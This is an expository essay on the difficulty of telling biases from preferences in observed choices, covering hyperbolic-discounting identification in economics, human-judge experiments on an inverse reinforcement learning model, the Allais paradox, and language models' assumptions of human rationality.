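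Abbring and Daljord (2019) argue in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* that this last step fails. In one of their counterexamples, three measurements each equal the sum of the same two unknown numbers, like three receipts for the same coffee and cake that show only the total. This gives three equations in two unknowns. Three totals picked at random would almost always differ from one another, so no pair of prices would fit them. Real receipts all show the same total, which makes them one of the rare exceptions that the theorem does not cover, and we cannot work out the price of the coffee from any number of them.

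Abbring and Daljord therefore call the claim void. They also point out that Fang and Wang never checked the technical condition and counted too many restrictions. For example, with one alternative to staying at home and two possible values each for x_r and x_e, Fang and Wang's formula gives four restrictions, but only two are independent, so the model has fewer equations than unknowns.

This removes Fang and Wang's proof that choice data of this kind could determine their estimates, but it doesn't show that the estimates are wrong. Abbring and colleagues later studied a simpler model in which people are fully sophisticated, meaning that they correctly foresee their own bias. They proved that, with two suitable exclusion restrictions, only a finite number of pairs of β and δ fit the data. The maximum number depends on how many periods or states the model has. They think the mammography model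 may be identified after all, but their method relies on full sophistication, and Abbring and Daljord regarded the partially naive case as an open question.

### Identified but hard to estimate

Abbring and colleagues found that even where their proof applies, β and δ are hard to estimate precisely on their own, although their product βδ is easy to estimate precisely. The two parameters have nearly the same effect on the choices that the exclusion restrictions compare.

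The mammogram example can show this if the benefit is spread over two years. Benefits next year then have weight βδ, and benefits the year after have βδ². Suppose 27% of women get a mammogram at first. One exclusion restriction compares them with women whose benefit is larger by 4 next year and by 1 the year after. Another compares them with women whose benefit is larger by 4 next year and by 2 the year after. The table compares a strongly present-biased population with one that has no present bias but is very impatient in general.

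| Group | β = 0.5, δ = 0.95 | β = 1, δ = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting group | 26.9% go | 26.9% go |
| Benefit larger by 4 next year and 1 the year after | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Benefit larger by 4 next year and 2 the year after | 85.8% | 83.5% |

The whole case for present bias depends on a gap of 2.3 percentage points in the last row. With 300 women in that group, chance alone would often produce a gap this large. A larger sample would help, but the economist would also need to know the benefits in both years very accurately.

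Abbring and colleagues demonstrated the imprecision with a simulated three-period model. They report that it also appeared in data on margarine purchases, for which they had many natural exclusion restrictions. The version posted in 2025 omits the margarine results because the authors could not access the data and the results had not been cleared for release, so readers can check only the simulation and the reasoning.

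They suggest that exclusion restrictions do not capture what distinguishes present bias from mere impatience, which is that preferences reverse as an option comes closer.

### Commitment

People who foresee such a reversal may accept a possible penalty to prevent it. Suppose the clinic offers an appointment for next year with a penalty of 2 for missing it. The present-biased woman with u = −3 and B = 4 values the appointment today at 0.5 × (−3 + 4) = 0.5, because both the unpleasantness and the benefit are still in the future. If she is Sophisticated, she knows that on the day she will value the examination at −1 and, without the penalty, will probably stay at home. The penalty would make staying at home worse than going, so she accepts the offer. The woman who strongly dislikes the examination expects a loss of 1 even a year ahead, so she refuses.

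Economists have therefore treated demand for commitment as evidence of present bias. The offer should include no immediate benefit, because a free gift for signing might attract women with no present bias. A refusal is harder to interpret. A Naive woman expects to attend anyway, so she sees no reason to accept a penalty. Others may refuse so that they can stay at home if they are ill that day.

Observing choices over time also helps to reveal naivety. Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi used exclusion restrictions to study time-inconsistent preferences in the demand for insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect people from malaria-carrying mosquitoes. According to Abbring and colleagues, the study showed that a particular set of restrictions uniquely determines time preferences in a three-period model, even if people are partially naive.

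In a simple three-period version of such a problem, a household first decides whether to buy a net, then whether to treat it again with insecticide, and is healthier in the last period if it did both. Treating the net again costs 3 and is worth 4 a period later. A household with β = 0.5 plans to do it, but when the time comes it compares a cost of 3 with a benefit of 2 and leaves the net untreated. The treatment decision depends on β, and the purchase decision depends on β̃ as well, because a net is worth less to a household that expects not to treat it again. A Naive household would buy the net and then fail to treat it, but so would a household that ran out of money after buying it.

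Researchers can also measure naivety by asking people what they expect to do, as Chaloupka and colleagues did with smokers, but this assumes that people answer honestly.

### Other explanations for the same choices

Both the restriction on today's utility and the assumption about people's beliefs can be wrong without any sign in the data. Fang and Wang assume that women have *rational expectations*, meaning that their beliefs about how their situation will change match the true probabilities. This assumption is common in dynamic discrete choice, and it excludes false beliefs from the list of biases.

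In the two-group example, 27% of the women with a benefit of 4 had a mammogram and 73% of those with a benefit of 8. Present bias was one explanation, but at least two others fit exactly as well:

| Explanation | Log odds when the benefit is 4 | Log odds when it is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias (β = 0.5) | −3 + 0.5 × 4 = −1 | −3 + 0.5 × 8 = 1 |
| No present bias, but women at higher risk dread the result more | −5 + 4 = −1 | −7 + 8 = 1 |
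| No present bias, but women believe the benefit is half its true size | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 + 4 = 1 |

An economist who uses the exclusion restriction and assumes correct beliefs will report β = 0.5 in all three cases. The dread is a preference that violates the exclusion restriction. A variable such as a mother's illness could easily cause this violation, since it may change both a woman's risk and how she feels in the waiting room. The false belief does not violate the restriction, because the examination is equally unpleasant for both groups, but this belief is a second bias that the model omits.

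These explanations call for different kinds of help. Present-biased women might benefit from the appointment with a penalty. Women who underestimate the benefit need accurate information. Those with a benefit of 4 would refuse the penalty because they think the examination isn't worth having. If dread is the explanation, women in the lower-risk group are right to stay at home on most days.

An experiment could distinguish the three explanations. If a doctor convinced the lower-risk women that the true benefit was 4, uptake would rise from 27% to 73% under the false-belief explanation and stay at 27% under the other two. Offering a penalty could then separate dread from present bias, provided that the present-biased women were Sophisticated. So real data can distinguish one specified bias from a taste when combined with the right outside information. But the economist has to think of each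 rival explanation before designing a test for it, and the estimate of β is only as reliable as the assumption that no other bias affects the choices.

Researchers can also use outside information in the opposite direction, inferring what people believe from what they are known to want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. They assumed that a server wants only to win the game, and used the direction of each serve to infer what the server believed about the chances of winning. This assumption is reasonable in professional tennis, but for mammograms, what the women want is one of the things in dispute.

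Similar problems arise in research on how people travel. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn that a flexible reward function can absorb errors in the data and the effects of options that were never available. A woman with no clinic within reach would look in the data like someone who dislikes mammograms. Habit causes the same problem if the model's description of a person's state omits past routines. Tran and colleagues ask for evidence from interventions, or from data generated with known preferences, to show that a model has recovered what travellers want. They find that transport research still has little evidence from interventions.

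## Human judges: what agreement with people shows

Alice and Beth exist only as routes on a map, so Evans and colleagues had no true preferences against which to check their restaurant model. They compared it with human judges instead, assuming that people are good at working out what others want when the setting is simple and familiar. They ran three experiments to test whether people interpreted the routes the way the model did.

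### Rating four explanations

In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups judged either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They then scored each of four explanations from 1 to 3.

| Explanations of Alice's walk | Explanations of Beth's walk |
|---|---|
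| The donut tempted her | She was avoiding temptation |
| She wanted variety | She wanted variety |
| She prefers donuts | She likes the walk |
| The cafe was too far | She wanted to try the noodles |

Temptation received the highest average score in both groups, but the experimenters had already made the main alternative explanations less plausible. The walker's accurate information ruled out a false belief, and two visits to the cafe made a simple preference for donuts unlikely. The result therefore shows that people accept temptation as an explanation once they know what the walker likes and knows, not that they would infer all of this from a single walk.

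The eight explanations came from a pilot study in which people explained the same walks in their own words. For each walk, Evans and colleagues used four of the most frequent answers. These answers included a wish for variety and a liking for the walk. The model could represent neither, so the experiment could not compare people's scores for these explanations with probabilities from the model.

Both missing explanations are preferences, so the model's list of possible rewards was too short. The pilot gives no sign that the model's list of biases was much shorter than the one people use for such scenes, since temptation is the only bias in the table. Rarer answers in the pilot may have included other biases, but the experiment did not offer them.

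### Explanations in people's own words

The second experiment dropped the ready-made answers. Thirty-one people wrote explanations of Alice's walk and 40 of Beth's, without seeing any earlier walks or knowing whether the walker was well informed. In this version, the two donut shops could differ in quality for Alice, and the Noodle Shop was closed for Beth. Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into four categories and matched three of them to conditions in the model:

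| Category | Condition in the model | What a typical answer suggested |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Alice thinks D1 is open with probability below 0.15, or Beth thinks the Noodle Shop is open with probability above 0.85 | The walker did not know of a nearer donut shop, or found the Noodle Shop closed on arrival |
| Preference | D2 is worth more than D1 | The walker may like the second donut shop better |
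| Temptation | Alice is Naive, or Beth is Sophisticated | Passing the donut shop was too much for the walker |
| Other | None | |

For each condition, they calculated the walk's probability under the model, then scaled the results to add up to one. The three named categories scored highest with both the model and the human judges, and few of the judges' answers were "Other". False beliefs and preferences now scored higher than temptation.

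This change from the first experiment is some evidence that people weigh explanations much as the model does. When the judges knew that the walker liked the cafe and was well informed, they favoured temptation. Without that knowledge, they more often gave explanations that would make the walk likely for a wider range of tastes. But they also wrote answers instead of scoring them, which may account for part of the difference.

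The agreement on the top three categories is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with four categories it only requires agreeing on which one comes last. Two random rankings would do that a quarter of the time for each walk, and here the catch-all category came last. The groups were also too small to compare precisely how often people gave each explanation. If 30% of the 31 people who judged Alice gave a particular explanation, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way.

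The model's scores also leave out how common each condition is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scaled scores are 0.40 for false belief, 0.30 for preference and 0.20 for temptation. If the model's prior spreads Alice's belief about D1 evenly between 0 and 1, only 15% of its agents doubt that D1 is open strongly enough to count as a false belief. Half of all its agents prefer D2 to D1, and a third are Naive. Multiplying each score by its share gives 0.06, 0.15 and about 0.07, so false belief falls from first place to last. People in the experiment were not asked whether they took such frequencies into account when explaining a walk.

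### What the small "Other" category means

The "Other" category may be nearly empty partly because of how the answers were sorted, and not only because people consider few kinds of explanation in familiar scenes. One person wrote of Alice's walk, "He did not know there was a closer location." Evans and colleagues gave this as an example of the explanation that the walker believes D1 is closed. Taken literally, the answer describes a walker who doesn't know D1 exists, which the model excludes because its agents know the map. The substitution does no harm here, since both kinds of ignorance lead to the same walk, but it shows how an answer from outside the model can end up in one of the model's categories. The "Preference" category is similarly broad, since a liking for long walks is also a preference, though not one between D1 and D2.

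The task also recorded only the explanations people chose to write down, and they might have accepted others. Small groups can also miss rare ideas. If one person in twenty would think of habit, about a fifth of groups of 31 would include nobody who did. These judges also had little reason to think of habit, because they had seen no earlier walks.

So people's own bias space may be fairly open, even though only a small part of it comes to mind when they see someone walk past a donut shop. It does seem to have limits, since people exclude the negated planners without being told to. None of the explanations that Evans and colleagues report has the walker working skilfully towards what they like least.

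### A majority of 27 to 23

In the third experiment, fifty people saw the three episodes in which the walker chooses a Donut Store twice and takes Beth's route to the cafe once, then judged directly which place the walker preferred. Evans and colleagues report that 54% said the cafe (95% confidence interval ±7 percentage points). The model gave the same preference a probability of 0.59.

Fifty-four per cent of 50 people is 27. If each person gave one answer, the standard error is 7 points and the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 68%. Even the interval of one standard error either way, from 47% to 61%, includes 50%. If all 50 people answered by tossing a coin, 27 or more would pick the cafe about a third of the time. The experiment therefore can't establish that most people would infer a preference for the cafe.

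The result does count against a cruder theory, that people assume someone values most whatever they choose most often. If that were so, everyone should have answered "donuts", and more than half did not. Evans and colleagues also conclude this, and the data support it much better than they support the claim that people's judgments match the model.

The 54% and the 0.59 are also hard to compare, because the first is a share of people and the second is a degree of belief. If all 50 judges had reasoned exactly like the model and given the likelier answer, all of them would have chosen the cafe. The two numbers should be close only if each judge picks an answer at random in proportion to its probability, or if judges start from different assumptions whose average happens to resemble the model's.

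The near-even split makes it hard to use human judgement as the standard. A model with the output "cafe" would agree with 27 of the judges and disagree with 23, and Evans and colleagues had no further information about the walker to determine which group was right.

### Knowledge or shared assumptions

Where people and the model agree, the short list may capture something that people know about each other. Most people have gone into a shop they had planned to walk past, and have heard others regret doing the same. They have years of practice at explaining such lapses, and the model's designers could draw on the same experience when they chose their three agent types.

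Armstrong and Mindermann instead attribute the judges' agreement to shared normative assumptions. The restaurant model may agree with the judges because its designers, being human too, share those assumptions and built them into it.

These accounts are compatible. People may share an assumption because it is true of people, and a judge who has felt temptation has some reason to expect it in others. But agreement between the judges and the model can't show that the assumption is true. Suppose Alice was following an old habit and preferred donuts all along. The judges and the model would still have seen the same walk, attributed it to temptation, and agreed just as often.

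Evans and colleagues recognise the limitation. Their two priorities for further work are finding an alternative to human judgement and using more realistic settings.

If judges simply read preferences off behaviour, it should not matter who the judge is. Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence that it does.

### Explanations in India and the United States

In 1984, Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours and found systematic differences. *Cultural difference in making attributions*, a textbook figure based on her data, shows that people in the United States gave a larger proportion of explanations that referred to the person, such as their personality or attitudes, rather than the situation, than Hindus in India did. *Cultural Variations in Cognition*, a chapter written for research on ageing, goes further and states that people in India, China and Japan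 do not make the "fundamental attribution error", which is the tendency to explain what others do by their character and to underrate their circumstances.

According to the passage that Armstrong and Mindermann quote from Miller, these differences between how Indians and Americans judged people reflected contrasting cultural ideas of what a person is, rather than differences in information or experience.

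In the textbook figure, the gap was also larger between adults than between children. This suggests that people acquire their habits of explanation as they grow up. That is compatible with the claim that normative assumptions are not learned from observation, because a child who hears adults explain behaviour is learning how those adults interpret it. A machine could learn the same thing from the same explanations, but it would then have the adults' assumptions without any evidence that they are correct.

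Miller's evidence bears only indirectly on Alice, because the distinction between person and situation is not the same as the one between preferences and biases. "She likes D2 better" refers to the person and "her route took her past the shop" refers to the situation, but the second can mean either that she gave in to temptation or that she changed her mind for a good reason. An experiment on biases would have to show the restaurant walks to judges in several cultures. Evans and colleagues do not describe their subjects' backgrounds, so their results can't show whether judgments of bias differ between cultures.

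### Disagreement over the Allais problem

Armstrong and Mindermann's second example is directly about what counts as a mistake. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices between lotteries. In a standard version, each lottery has 100 tickets, and one ticket decides the prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
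| First choice, B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A and then D. In each choice, both options give the same result on tickets 12–100. On the remaining tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. The *sure-thing principle*, formulated by the statistician Leonard Savage, holds that outcomes that are the same under both options should not affect the decision. Someone who follows it chooses either A and C or B and D.

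No values for the prizes can make A and D both optimal. Let nothing be worth 0, $1 million be worth 1 and $5 million be worth x. Choosing A requires

1 > 0.89 + 0.10x, so x < 1.1

and choosing D requires

0.10x > 0.11, so x > 1.1

An observer who allows rewards only for money must therefore conclude that the person made a mistake. But the person might also bitterly regret ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million. If this regret reduces the reward by r and x is 1.5, B is worth 0.89 + 0.15 − 0.01r, which is less than 1 whenever r is above 4. Choosing D doesn't involve turning down a certain prize, so D is still worth more than C (0.15 compared with 0.11). With this extra reward, choosing A and D is not a mistake.

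Savage himself chose inconsistently when Allais put such problems to him in 1952. After thinking it over, he decided he had made an error and changed his answer, whereas Allais considered the original choices reasonable. In the terms used here, Savage attributed the pattern to the planner and Allais to the reward function. Both understood the mathematics and knew what Savage had chosen.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to make choices involving hypothetical prizes, gave each person an argument against their choices, and let them choose again. Violating the principle was still the most common pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann use the study to show that people disagree about which answer is rational, and that some contradict their own earlier view after hearing an argument. Twenty-nine people are too few to estimate how common each view is, but enough to show that informed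 people can disagree.

A later experiment found more support for Savage. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reported in 2022 that 83% of their subjects wanted their choices to follow the sure-thing principle, and that three quarters of those subjects then broke it. When shown the conflict, 34% of those who broke it changed their choices and 16% gave up the principle. This suggests that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, though about half of the inconsistent subjects did neither.

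In *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making* (1999), Stanovich and West examined Slovic and Tversky's idea that people who understand a principle of rational choice more deeply are more likely to follow it. They compared people who differed in cognitive ability and in their inclination to reflect, and also gave subjects arguments for and against the standard answers. A designer could use tests like these to separate biases from preferences, counting a choice as a bias if people abandon it once they understand the alternatives. The designer would still have to assume that people's reflective choices show what they want, and that the arguments clarify their preferences without changing them.

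People's judgements of themselves don't provide a fixed standard either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, and that people partly overlook their own biases.

These disagreements are easier to reconcile with the restaurant results if agreement depends on the scene. Almost everyone has been tempted by something in a shop window and can describe the feeling, but few people have had to decide whether dread of losing a guaranteed million is a reason or an error. Human judgement is therefore most useful as a standard where a designer could have written down the common explanations anyway, and it gives less guidance about unfamiliar choices, where the designer needs it more.

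### Language models as judges

A language model trained on human writing is cheaper than a panel of human judges but may be a poor substitute. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu et al., 2024) compared several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large record of people's choices between gambles. When the models predicted or simulated these choices, their answers were closer to the choices that maximise expected payoff than to the ones people made.

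The same models agreed closely with people on a different task, inferring what someone wants from their choices. Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that people also tend to assume others are rational when interpreting their behaviour. The models had thus come to resemble how people expect each other to behave more than how people actually behave.

Here researchers could test an assumption shared by judges and models against recorded choices, and it turned out to be too generous. No such record exists for Alice's preferences. The donut scene also suggests temptation more readily than a choice between gambles does, so the judges in Evans and colleagues' study may have been more inclined to see a lapse. If a language model explained Alice's walk the same way, it might only be repeating what people usually write about donuts.
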